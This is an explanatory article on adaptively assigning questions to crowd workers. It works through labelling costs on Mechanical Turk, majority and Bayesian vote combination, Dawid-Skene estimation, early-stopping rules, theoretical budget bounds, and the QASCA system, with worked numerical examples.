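# Adaptive question assignment to crowd workers: labelling cost, answer accuracy and human feedback data

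## How crowd labels are bought and combined

Crowd labelling means paying many people, most of them strangers working online, to answer short questions about data. A question might ask whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, or whether the "iPad Two" and the "iPad 2" in a shop's database are the same product. Buyers want these answers in bulk, often to train machine-learning models. Any single answer may be wrong, so buyers usually pay several people to answer the same question and combine their answers into one inferred label.

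A crowdsourcing project needs a rule for which question each worker answers next and when a question has enough answers. The simplest rules ignore the answers already collected. Under adaptive assignment, a program uses answers as they arrive to send the next worker to the questions where one more answer should help most. Computer scientists developed most of the classic methods in the 2010s. How much those methods can save depends on what an answer costs and how the requester combines answers.

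### What a requester pays for

The best-known place to buy answers was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that ran from late 2005 until Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, says more than 500,000 people once signed up to work there. Kauffman was one of them and relied on the site as a full-time job.

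Requesters posted work on the marketplace, and workers did it. Each unit of work was called a Human Intelligence Task (HIT), which in labelling was typically a page with a small batch of questions. *Crowdsourced Data Management*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes the process. The requester designs the page, sets the price, the time limit and the number of workers who should answer, and publishes the task. Workers browse the available tasks, accept one and have to finish it within the time limit. The requester then approves or rejects the work, and pays only for approved work.

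Prices ran from a few cents to several dollars a task. Higher pay attracts more workers, so the job is finished sooner, but Li and colleagues warn that it does not always bring better answers. Simple labelling could cost less than a cent an answer. For *QASCA*, their 2015 paper on an adaptive system of the same name, Zheng, Wang and colleagues paid 12 cents for a HIT of 24 questions, or half a cent an answer. At that rate, three answers to each of 1,000 questions cost $15.

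Amazon charged requesters a commission on top of the reward. The last version of its *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20% of the reward, with a minimum of one cent, and a further 20% on any HIT that ten or more workers were to complete. The minimum made one-question HITs poor value, since a one-cent reward cost the requester two cents. The surcharge applied to all ten rewards, so adding a tenth worker at a 10-cent reward raised the total from $1.08 to $1.40.

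Low prices per question can still add up to a large bill. Li and colleagues give the example of finding every pair of entries that refer to the same thing in a 10,000-entry database. There are about 50 million pairs, so getting one answer per pair at one cent each would cost $500,000. The low prices also meant low earnings for workers. According to *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, although requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average. The gap came partly from a group of requesters who posted large numbers of low-paid HITs, and partly from the unpaid time workers spent on things other than the HIT itself.

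Requesters know very little about who is answering their questions. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality*, describe a workforce with mixed motives and expertise, generally less accurate than trained in-house staff but cheaper and easier to reach. Some workers cheat, others are careful but lack the knowledge they need, and some questions are hard for everybody. The standard protection is to pay several people to answer the same question, and this repetition accounts for most of the spending.

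By default, requesters spread repeated answers evenly across questions. On Mechanical Turk, the requester normally fixed the contents of every HIT before any worker saw it, and the same number of workers completed each one. Round-robin assignment also gives every question the same number of answers, because a program hands out the questions in rotation. Random assignment gives each arriving worker a random draw from the questions that worker has not yet seen, so the number of answers per question is equal only on average. Researchers have used both as baselines for adaptive methods, and the choice between them matters.

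### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine answers is majority vote, which picks the label that most workers chose. Its accuracy is easy to compute if all workers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Suppose three workers answer a yes/no question and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which totals 78.4%. With five workers, adding the probabilities that three, four or five are right gives 83.7%.

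The second and third answers together add 8.4 percentage points to accuracy, the fourth and fifth add 5.3, and a sixth and seventh would add only 3.7, though each answer costs as much as the first. If workers are right less than half the time, adding more of them lowers accuracy. Three workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

Random assignment is a weaker baseline than round-robin assignment because it spreads answers unevenly. When 1,000 questions receive 3,000 answers at random, about one question in twenty gets no answer, while others get six or seven. If workers are right 70% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties and unanswered questions, the expected accuracy is about 75%. Round-robin assignment, which gives each question three answers, gets 78.4% for the same money. If an adaptive method beats random assignment by three points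 on such questions, the gain may come only from spreading the answers evenly.

Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, call majority voting naive but note that requesters use it widely. It is naive because it assumes that workers make mistakes independently and are equally accurate. Mistakes are often not independent. A misleading product photo can mislead all five workers, so their majority vote does not reach the expected 83.7% accuracy. Workers also differ in accuracy. Suppose three workers have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. Their average is still 70%, and the majority is right 79.2% of the time, but using only the best worker's answers would give 90%.

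### Weighing answers by skill

A requester can only do that after finding out who the good worker is. If the accuracies are known, an obvious fix is to weight each vote by the worker's accuracy and pick the label with the largest total. Li and colleagues give an example where workers with accuracies 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 answer yes, yes and no. Majority vote returns yes, while the weighted vote narrowly returns no, by 0.9 to 0.8.

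That narrow margin is misleading, because a worker who is right only 20% of the time on a yes/no question is wrong 80% of the time. A yes from such a worker is decent evidence for no. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gets this right. Start with a prior, meaning the share of questions for which each label is correct. Then, for each label in turn, multiply its prior by the probability that each worker would have given the answer they gave if that label were the true one:

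P(label | answers) ∝ P(label) × P(answer of worker 1 | label) × P(answer of worker 2 | label) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one. These form the posterior, which is the probability of each possible label given the answers so far and the estimated skill of the workers who gave them. In Li and colleagues' case, with equal priors, the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012 for yes and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 for no, so the posterior is 4% for yes and 96% for no.

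For yes/no questions with equal priors, the rule is a weighted vote. The correct weight for a worker of accuracy *m* is log(*m*/(1 − *m*)), which is zero for a worker who guesses at random and negative for one who does worse. The workers with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 get weights of about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best worker always outvotes the other two.

When there are more than two labels, something has to be said about how a worker goes wrong as well as how often. The simplest worker model is a single accuracy figure *m*, with the remaining probability shared equally among the wrong labels. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with a question that has three labels, all equally likely beforehand. A worker of accuracy 0.7 has chosen label 3, and a worker of accuracy 0.6 has chosen label 1. The more accurate worker picks any particular wrong label with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15, the other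 with probability 0.4/2 = 0.2. The products are:

- label 1: 0.15 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.03
- label 2: 0.15 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.01
- label 3: 0.7 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.0467

Dividing by their sum gives a posterior of 0.346, 0.115 and 0.539 (the last figure is nearer 0.538, but Zheng and colleagues' rounding makes the three add up to one). Majority vote would have produced a tie. The posterior favours label 3, but gives it only slightly better than an even chance of being correct. Adaptive methods need this measure of uncertainty because it helps a program judge where another answer would be useful.

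The richer worker model is the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each answer. Li and colleagues give this one for a worker who labels the sentiment of sentences:

| True label | Answers "positive" | Answers "neutral" | Answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to one. If this worker answers "positive" and the three labels were equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 60% positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative. A single accuracy figure would have split the remaining 40% or so evenly between neutral and negative, hiding the fact that this worker mostly confuses positive with neutral. The extra detail requires estimating six free numbers per worker for three labels, instead of the simple model's one.

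### Estimating skill without knowing the answers

The requester starts out knowing neither the workers' accuracies nor the true labels. The requester could easily score the workers against known labels, or use Bayes' rule to infer the labels from known accuracies.

The classic way out is older than the internet. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, in which the people who record a patient's details make errors and the patient's true response may not be available. They estimated each observer's error rates anyway, with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM. It alternates between two calculations:

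1. Take the current confusion matrices and priors as correct, and compute the posterior for every question by Bayes' rule.
2. Take those posteriors as correct, and recompute every worker's confusion matrix and the priors from them.

The program repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing. The second is ordinary counting, but with fractions of questions. Suppose a worker has answered three questions whose current posteriors for "positive" are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, saying "positive" to the first two and "neutral" to the third. The three questions count as 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.0 positive questions. The worker said "positive" on 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 of those, so the new estimate of how often this worker recognises a positive is 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. The new prior for a label is its average posterior over all questions.

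Agreement drives the loop. A worker who keeps siding with well-supported labels gains weight, and the labels that worker supports then become more probable. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", which fairly describes its progress but not necessarily its result. Jin and colleagues point out that the estimates are only locally optimal, so a poor starting point can lead to a poor result. The loop also has no evidence other than agreement, so if most workers share a misconception, it will rate them highly for it and mark down the few who got the question right.

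### When the confusion matrix is worth having

Zheng and colleagues compared the two worker models on answers they had bought on Mechanical Turk for five labelling jobs. In their results, accuracy is the share of questions whose inferred label is correct. F-score is calculated for one target label, such as "same product", and combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that were reported.

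| Job | Measure | Confusion matrix | Single accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two films is older | Accuracy | 93.33% | 93.33% |
| Tweet sentiment, three labels | Accuracy | 87.09% | 78.64% |
| Whether two products are the same | F-score | 82.02% | 72.80% |
| Finding positive tweets | F-score | 91.73% | 92.61% |
| Finding negative tweets | F-score | 88.43% | 87.01% |

Using the matrix instead of a single accuracy figure improved results by more than eight points on tweet sentiment and more than nine on product matching. It made little difference elsewhere, and the simple model did slightly better on positive tweets. The matrix can record that workers make some mistakes more often than others, which a single figure cannot. Workers mistake a positive tweet for a neutral one more often than for a negative one. In product matching, "same" is the harder label to get right, because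 one differing feature proves that two items are different, while calling them the same means checking every feature. The film question has no such imbalance, and the matrix did not improve results there.

These conditions favour the matrix, though. Zheng and colleagues computed both worker models from the known true labels, using a random 80% of each worker's questions and averaging over more than 1,000 repetitions. A real requester has to estimate the matrices with something like Dawid and Skene's loop, and the extra error will reduce the accuracy of a model with six free parameters more than that of a model with one. The table is good evidence that workers' mistakes have a structure worth knowing, but it is less clear how much of the nine-point difference would remain in ordinary use.

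### The cold start

How reliably a worker's accuracy can be estimated depends largely on how many answers the worker gives. Jin and colleagues identify the main weakness of Dawid and Skene's model as its unreliable matrix estimates when each worker gives few answers. Having more possible labels makes this worse, because the size of the matrix grows with the square of their number. In the tweet-sentiment job, QASCA received 3,000 answers from 101 workers, or about 30 each. If the three labels were equally common, that is about ten answers for each row of a worker's matrix. A worker who recognises neutral tweets 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten right about one time in six, and would then appear to be at least 80% accurate on neutral tweets, even to someone who knew all the true labels.

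A new worker has no past answers from which to estimate accuracy, a difficulty known as the cold start. The program must therefore use an assumed accuracy to calculate the posterior. If a newcomer is the first to answer a yes/no question with equal priors, the probability that the answer is right equals the assumed accuracy. Zheng and colleagues mention treating each worker as perfect at first, an assumption they take from earlier work. This can only be a starting value, because one answer from a perfect worker makes a label certain, whatever imperfect workers answer later, and two perfect workers who disagree leave every label with a probability of zero.

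More cautious starting estimates of a worker's matrix draw on data from other workers. Jin and colleagues describe models that group workers with similar habits and pull each worker's matrix towards the group's, and others that blend each matrix with a single one for the whole workforce. A requester can also pay to test workers with gold questions, whose correct answers are already known. Otherwise the program has to wait for workers to answer more questions. Zheng and colleagues found that their estimated matrices got closer to the true ones as workers completed more HITs, so an adaptive method makes its earliest choices with its least accurate information about the workers.

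AI developers pay crowd workers to judge which of two AI outputs is better, a task called a preference comparison. They use the answers to train a reward model to score AI outputs as people would. They then use those scores to train other AI systems, so the workers' judgments, including their mistakes, affect that training.

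## Stopping early on easy questions: where the saving comes from

A question that nearly every worker gets right needs fewer answers than one that a third of them get wrong, but equal assignment gives both the same number. Hettiachchi and colleagues treat the number of answers per question as an assignment problem in its own right. *Quality-Assured Synchronized Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how a preset number leaves some questions uncertain and assigns others more workers than they need.

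### A thousand questions, two hundred of them hard

Suppose a requester has 1,000 yes/no questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. Each worker is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 65% of the time on the hard ones. Workers make mistakes independently, and the requester cannot tell in advance which questions are hard.

With three answers to each of 1,000 questions, majority vote gets 93.8% of the labels right. Collecting five answers each takes 2,000 more answers and raises accuracy to 95.2%. Most of the extra money adds little accuracy, because 1,600 of the additional answers go to easy questions, where they correct about five labels. The other 400 go to hard questions and correct about nine.

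Now suppose the requester keeps asking each question only until one label leads by two votes. Write *p* for the chance that an answer is right and *q* = 1 − *p* for the chance that it is wrong. The lead can reach two only after an even number of answers, so it helps to take the answers in pairs. Both are right with probability *p*², both are wrong with probability *q*², and otherwise they cancel out and the count starts again from level. Each pair therefore ends the questioning with probability *p*² + *q*², which makes the average number of pairs 1/(*p*² + *q*²). This gives:

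- accuracy = *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²)
- expected number of answers = 2/(*p*² + *q*²)

An easy question takes 2.21 answers on average and gets the right label 99.7% of the time, while a hard one takes 3.67 answers and gets the right label 77.5% of the time. Overall, stopping early takes about 2,502 answers and reaches 95.3% accuracy, which is slightly better than collecting five answers for every question, at half the cost.

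| Plan | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers each | 3,000 | 93.8% |
| Five answers each | 5,000 | 95.2% |
| Three for easy questions, seven for hard ones | 3,800 | 95.4% |
| Stop at a lead of two | about 2,502 | 95.3% |
| Thirteen answers each | 13,000 | 97.4% |
| Stop at a lead of three | about 4,126 | 97.3% |

The third plan, which is only possible if you already know which questions are hard, helps show where the saving comes from. Knowing the difficulty reduces the number of answers from 5,000 to 3,800. The other 1,300 or so answers saved come from stopping when the first answers happen to agree. This saving remains even if every question is equally difficult. When workers are right 70% of the time on every question, stopping at a lead of two takes 3.45 answers on average and gives 84.5% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for five answers each.

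The part of the saving that depends on question difficulty grows as the requester asks for more accuracy. Stopping when one answer leads by three votes gives 97.3% accuracy. Matching that with a fixed number of answers would take thirteen per question, because accuracy on the hard questions improves slowly with each extra answer and the easy questions have to get the same number.

### Rules for deciding when to stop

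Stopping at a lead of two, like majority vote, ignores differences in workers' skill. *CDAS* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that uses the posterior instead. The system first calculates how many workers a majority vote would need to reach the requester's target accuracy. If workers are right 70% of the time and the target is 90%, it needs nine workers. As the answers arrive, the system recalculates the posterior for each label and checks whether the remaining answers could change the result.

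Liu and colleagues tried three versions of that check. All of them imagine that every remaining worker, each of average accuracy, votes for the label now in second place:

- MinMax stops if the leading label would still be ahead after all those votes.
- ExpMax stops if the leader's posterior today is higher than the runner-up's would be after those votes.
- MinExp stops if the leader's posterior after those votes would be higher than the runner-up's is today.

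With five planned workers who are each right 70% of the time, and two labels, MinMax waits until a label has three votes. That takes 3.9 answers on average and never changes the outcome of the five-way vote. ExpMax stops at a lead of two, or at the fifth answer if no label gets that far ahead. It takes 3.0 answers, and accuracy falls from 83.7% to 81.9%. (MinExp is the same rule as ExpMax when there are only two labels.)

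Liu and colleagues tested the rules on Mechanical Turk with tweets about films, which workers labelled positive, neutral or negative. MinMax used 20% fewer workers than planned and ExpMax more than 50% fewer, and both met the target accuracy at every level tested. MinExp missed the target at a few levels. Liu and colleagues recommended ExpMax, but their baseline made its saving look larger. The planned number of workers was what a majority vote would need, while CDAS weighted answers by skill and so would have exceeded the target accuracy even without stopping early. CDAS also required estimates of the workers' skill, for which the researchers made 20% of the questions in each HIT gold questions.

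Stopping rules, like majority vote, go wrong when most workers make the same mistake. In one tweet from the test, the writer was disowning a nephew for saying that a film "sucks". The tweet was positive about the film, but most workers saw "sucks" and marked it negative. A stopping rule would tend to close such a question quickly, with high confidence in the wrong label.

*Asking the right questions in crowd data sourcing* (Boim, Greenshpan and colleagues, 2012) presents AskIt!, which was demonstrated as a quiz game for people attending a database conference. AskIt! aims to reduce uncertainty with as few questions as possible by choosing what to ask and whom to ask. According to Zheng and colleagues, it tracks how certain the answer to each question is and puts the least certain questions in the next worker's HIT. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes/no question is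 1 when the posterior is 50–50, 0.47 at 90–10 and 0.08 at 99–1. Easy questions soon drop to the back of the queue, so they stop receiving answers without anyone having set a threshold.

Neither method assigns a penalty to a mistake. *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that decide whether to request another vote by comparing the expected value of submitting the current label with that of asking again, given who has answered so far and how hard the question seems. In live experiments on Mechanical Turk, across voting and two more complicated kinds of job, these programs produced better results than non-adaptive control at equal or lower cost.

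In *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) sought a guarantee. They adapted the multi-armed bandit, a classic problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. In their version the machines are crowds, such as workers from different suppliers, and each play buys one opinion on a single question. The program has to decide which crowd to ask next and when to stop. Asking the crowds in rotation is a poor strategy because, if only one of n crowds knows anything about the question, it can cost about n times as much as asking that crowd alone.

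For a single crowd, their rule is to stop after *N* answers if the most popular label leads the next by more than *C*√*N* votes. The requester chooses *C* based on how much error they can tolerate. The threshold grows with √*N* because chance alone produces leads of about that size. With *C* = 1.5, the lead has to exceed 3 votes after four answers and 15 after a hundred.

Abraham and colleagues define a question's gap as the difference between the shares of workers who favour the top two labels. The number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/gap², and they prove that no rule can do much better. In the example above the gaps are 0.9 and 0.3, so the hard question needs about nine times as many answers as the easy one for the same reliability.

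### When equal assignment is nearly as good

For a while, the theory seemed to show that none of this was worth much. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied yes/no questions that are all equally difficult, answered by workers who do one batch and never return. In their model, the only property of the crowd that matters is σ², the average of (2*p* − 1)² over workers, where *p* is a worker's accuracy. It is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. A crowd in which 30% of workers are perfect and the rest guess has σ² = 0.3.

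Their scheme fixes everything in advance. Each question goes to the same number of workers, and a random pattern decides which questions share a batch. Afterwards a program estimates the labels and the workers' reliability together, in a loop much like Dawid and Skene's. To bring the average error down to ε, given enough questions and large enough batches, it is sufficient to collect

(32/σ²) × ln(2/ε) answers per question.

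Karger and colleagues also proved that no scheme, even one that uses all earlier answers to choose each question, can guarantee an error of ε with fewer answers per question than some constant times (1/σ²) × ln(1/(2ε)). The two expressions grow in the same way as the crowd gets worse or the target stricter, so under these assumptions adaptive assignment can improve only the constant. Majority vote does worse because the number of answers it needs grows with 1/σ⁴, so halving σ² quadruples that number but only doubles the number their scheme needs.

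A difference in "only the constant" could still be large here. For σ² = 0.3 and a 5% error, the sufficient number is 393 answers per question, while the proven minimum for fixed schemes is just under four. That gap is too wide for the theorem to rule out the saving from 5 answers to 3.45 in the equal-difficulty example above, a saving that a requester would welcome. However, an adaptive scheme has to wait for answers before it can choose what to ask next, while a fixed scheme can send out every batch at once.

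The result also concerns the worst crowd with a given σ², and Karger and colleagues give a case where adaptive assignment does much better than fixed assignment. The crowd is the one with 30% perfect workers and 70% guessers. The adaptive scheme splits 10,000 questions into 100 groups of 100 and gives the first group to one worker after another until two of them agree on all 100 answers. It then accepts those answers and moves to the next group. Two guessers would almost never match on all 100, so with a budget of ten answers per question, the error is practically zero. Any fixed scheme with the same budget gets at least 1.4% wrong, because some questions will reach only guessers. However, the adaptive method needs perfect workers, and without them its error approaches 50% as the number of questions grows.

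The negative result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that every worker is new, so a program cannot learn who is good and send them more questions. The second is that all questions are equally difficult.

### What varying difficulty adds

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, dropped the second assumption. In their model, even a worker who never slips may see an ambiguous question either way. If a share *v* of such workers would say yes, the question's difficulty parameter is

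λ = (2*v* − 1)².

λ is higher for easier questions, ranging from 0 when perfect workers split evenly to 1 when the answer is obvious. The number of answers a question needs is proportional to 1/λ. A fixed scheme has no information about which questions are hard, so it has to give every question as many answers as the hardest one needs. An adaptive scheme can give each question roughly the number it needs, so the average number of answers per question scales with the average of 1/λ instead of its largest value. In the table, λ_min is the λ of the hardest question, and λ_avg is one divided by the average of 1/λ.

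| Questions | Scheme | Answers per question, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | Fixed or adaptive | (1/σ²) × log(1/ε) |
| Varying | Fixed | (1/(λ_min σ²)) × log(1/ε) |
| Varying | Adaptive | (1/(λ_avg σ²)) × log(1/ε) |

The saving is the ratio λ_avg/λ_min. In the example of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, if we treat the workers as identical, 1/λ is about 1.2 for the easy questions and 11.1 for the hard ones, with an average of 3.2. The ratio is therefore 11.1/3.2, or about 3.5. This is close to the result in the earlier table at 97% accuracy, where collecting thirteen answers per question costs 3.2 times as much as stopping at a lead of three.

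The ratio is largest when hard questions are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were hard, it would be nearly 8. But the ratio applies to accuracy targets high enough that the hard questions must be answered correctly too. With only 20 hard questions, three answers per question would already give 98.7% accuracy, and many requesters would accept that.

Khetan and Oh's scheme works in rounds. It collects a few answers to every question and computes a score for each question. The sign of the score gives the label, and its size gives the confidence. Questions with large enough scores keep their labels permanently. The others go on to later rounds, and the scheme collects at least twice as many answers per question each time it moves to a harder group. The assignment is fixed within a round, much as in Karger and colleagues' scheme, so the requester has to wait only between rounds.

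In a simulation with 1,800 questions at three levels of difficulty, and a crowd of 30% perfect workers and 70% guessers, the scheme needed 180 answers per question to reduce the error to 0.2%, while the fixed version needed 360. The formula predicted that the scheme would need 157.5, a slightly larger saving. All these numbers are far higher than the three or five answers a requester might buy, and the simulated scheme started out knowing how difficulty was distributed across the questions. The proof makes a stronger assumption, that the program always knows the average difficulty of the remaining questions. The result therefore explains why adaptive stopping reduces the number of answers needed and what the saving depends on, but it does not predict how much a small labelling job would save.

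### Questions that never settle

If workers split evenly on just one question, λ_min and λ_avg are both zero, and both budgets become infinite. More answers cannot settle such a question because the crowd has no majority answer.

Requiring a fixed lead hides the problem, because the program eventually accepts a label even when workers are evenly split. With *p* = *q* = ½, the formula gives an average of four answers for a lead of two, and the accepted label is no better than a coin toss. For a lead of *k*, the average is *k*² answers. If a program requires 99% confidence and assumes its workers are right 70% of the time, it needs a lead of six. An easy question, which workers answer correctly 95% of the time, reaches that lead in fewer than seven answers on average. An evenly split question takes 36 on average, and the program then reports 99% confidence in a label that is still no better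 than a coin toss, because it assumes that workers are as accurate on this question as on the others.

More careful rules will usually never stop on an evenly split question. Abraham and colleagues prove that if a rule treats the labels alike and keeps its error below ρ however small the gap between them, the chance that it ever stops on an even split is at most 2ρ. This is because an even split looks almost the same as a 50.1–49.9 split over any limited number of answers. A rule that often stopped on the first would also often stop on the second, and would then pick the wrong label nearly half the time. A requester who wants at most 5% error must therefore accept at least a 90% chance that the rule never stops collecting answers to an evenly split question. Sending workers to the most uncertain question, as AskIt! does, makes this worse because it keeps choosing the evenly split one.

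Near-even splits are common enough to matter. Abraham and colleagues looked at about 3,000 real tasks, mostly judgments of search results, each with answers from at least 50 people. They found that the gaps between the top two answers' vote shares were spread almost evenly over their range. If that range is 0 to 1, about one question in ten splits more closely than 55 to 45. In the CDAS experiment, about 15% of tweets never had a label with more than half the votes, however many workers answered. Abraham and colleagues also simulated their stopping rule on 10,000 two-label questions, and it kept the error below 5% with fewer than eight workers per question on average. But the simulation used only gaps of 0.05 or more, which left out the questions that would have needed the most workers.

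The usual remedy is to cap the number of answers per question, as Abraham and colleagues do in a later version of their rule. But the cap also cuts off questions that are merely hard, because the program cannot distinguish them from hopeless ones. In the 1,000-question example, capping the lead-of-two rule at five answers per question saves about 120 answers and lowers accuracy from 95.3% to 94.7%, with nearly all of the loss on the hard questions.

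A program can also give up on hard questions sooner if it estimates difficulty as votes come in. In Dai and colleagues' model, a worker's accuracy falls towards 50% as a question approaches maximum difficulty, where another vote adds no information and is not worth buying. The requester still has to decide what to record for the question. When no label wins, CDAS splits the tweet between labels, say 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative, in its summary of opinion about the film. This shows the disagreement that a forced label would hide, and it may be the better answer where workers really do hold different opinions.

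## Choosing the questions with the largest expected gain: QASCA

CDAS and AskIt! send workers to questions that are still uncertain, which only indirectly serves the requester's goal of better final labels. QASCA, which Zheng and colleagues built on top of Mechanical Turk, targets label quality directly. Each time a worker asks for a HIT, it predicts how much that worker's answers would improve the inferred labels, using the requester's chosen quality measure, and fills the HIT with the questions that have the largest predicted improvement.

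### What happens when a worker asks for a HIT

The requester first gives QASCA the questions, the possible labels, the number of questions per HIT (*k*), the price of a HIT, the total budget and the quality measure (accuracy or F-score). QASCA then responds to two kinds of event.

When a worker finishes a HIT, QASCA stores the answers, re-estimates the workers' confusion matrices with the EM loop, and recomputes the posterior of every question. These posteriors form the current matrix, which has one row per question and one column per label.

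When a worker requests a HIT, the program does four things:

1. It lists the questions that this worker has not yet had.
2. For each one, it works out how likely the worker is to give each answer, and draws one answer at random with those probabilities.
3. It updates the question's posterior by Bayes' rule, as if the worker had really given that answer. The updated rows make up the predicted matrix.
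4. It subtracts the highest probability in the question's current row from the highest in its predicted row. The difference is the question's benefit, and the *k* questions with the largest benefits go into the HIT.

Zheng and colleagues give an example with six two-label questions and two questions per HIT. A worker who is right 75% of the time has already answered two of the six, leaving questions A, B, C and D. The more likely label has a posterior probability of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for D, while C's two labels are tied at 0.5.

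For question A, the worker will give the likelier label with probability 0.75 if it is right and 0.25 if it is wrong, so the total probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the random draw produces that answer, the posterior rises to 0.6/0.65 = 0.923, and the benefit is 0.923 − 0.8 = 0.123. The next table shows all four questions, with the benefit when the draw agrees with the likelier label. The last column, which QASCA does not use, averages the change over both possible answers.

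| Question | Posterior now | Chance the worker agrees | Highest posterior if the worker agrees | Highest posterior if the worker disagrees | Benefit if the draw agrees | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 65% | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.123 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 55% | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.218 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.7 | 60% | 0.875 | 0.563 | 0.175 | 0.05 |

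QASCA therefore gives this worker B and C. (Zheng and colleagues print 0.212 for B's benefit, but their own posteriors give 0.218.)

### Why picking the largest benefits is optimal

A program can compute the expected accuracy of its labels without knowing the true ones. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with two questions whose inferred labels have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Both labels are right with probability 0.48 and exactly one is right with probability 0.44, so the expected accuracy is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 70%, which is the average of 0.8 and 0.6.

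The same holds for any number of questions. The program maximizes expected accuracy by returning the most probable label for each question, and the expected accuracy is then the average of those labels' probabilities. In the six-question example, it starts at 70.8%.

Each question adds its own term to that average. Putting a question in the HIT replaces its current row with its predicted row and leaves every other row alone, so for *n* questions:

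expected accuracy after the HIT = expected accuracy now + (sum of the benefits of the chosen questions)/*n*

The sum is largest when the program takes the *k* largest benefits. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four questions from 1,000, but QASCA only needs to compute 1,000 benefits and pick the top four. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of questions.

The choice is exactly optimal given the predicted matrix, but that matrix depends on random draws and on estimates of the worker's skill. The choice is also optimal only for the present HIT, and the best choice for one HIT may not be the best way to spend a whole budget.

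### Answers that cannot change the label

Drawing a single answer is a shortcut for the usual calculation of expected gain, which averages over all the answers the worker might give, weighting each by its probability. Under the usual definition, an answer adds to expected accuracy only if it could change the inferred label. Question A's label stays the same whether the worker agrees with it, which raises its posterior to 0.923, or disagrees, which lowers it to 0.571. Its average probability of being right is 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.8, the same as before the answer.

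On a two-label question, if a worker has accuracy *m*, above one half, and the likelier label has posterior *p*, the average gain is *m* − *p*, or zero if *p* is at least *m*. A worker who is right 75% of the time therefore adds 0.25 on a tied question, 0.15 at a posterior of 0.6, and nothing from 0.75 upwards.

By this measure, B and C are the best pair for the worker in the example, but QASCA would choose them only about 61% of the time. In the other cases, the answer drawn for B disagrees with B's current label, so B's benefit drops to 0.067 and QASCA chooses A or D instead of B.

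Averaging removes the luck but creates a more serious problem. Suppose that all workers are right 75% of the time and that every question has received one answer. Every posterior is then 0.75, and the average gain from one more answer is zero for every question, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. Yet two more answers to the same question would raise its accuracy from 75% to 84.4%. The first may disagree with the existing answer and produce a tie, which the second then breaks. A rule that calculates the gain from only the next answer misses this improvement, because accuracy doesn't rise until the second extra answer.

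Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, proved how badly this can perform. They describe each yes/no question by the share of workers who would say yes, and the correct label is whichever answer most of the crowd would choose. Before any answers arrive, the program treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each answer then changes its estimate of the share and the probability that most workers would say yes.

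In their small example, three questions have received five answers in total, and there is money for one more. The first question has two yes answers, the second has one yes and one no, and the third has one yes.

| Answers so far | Change if the next answer is yes | Change if it is no | Average gain | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | +1/16 | −3/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Yes, no | +3/16 | +3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
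| Yes | +1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

The changes are in the probability that the inferred label is right. With only one answer left to buy, choosing the question with the largest average gain is correct, and it selects the tied question. With a larger budget this rule fails, because Chen and colleagues show that under their model the average gain is zero for every question that is not exactly tied. The rule therefore buys one answer for each question, after which every gain is zero. If it then chooses the first question on the list, it keeps choosing that question, however large the budget. If it chooses at random among questions with equal gains, it behaves much like random assignment, and in their simulations it did only slightly better.

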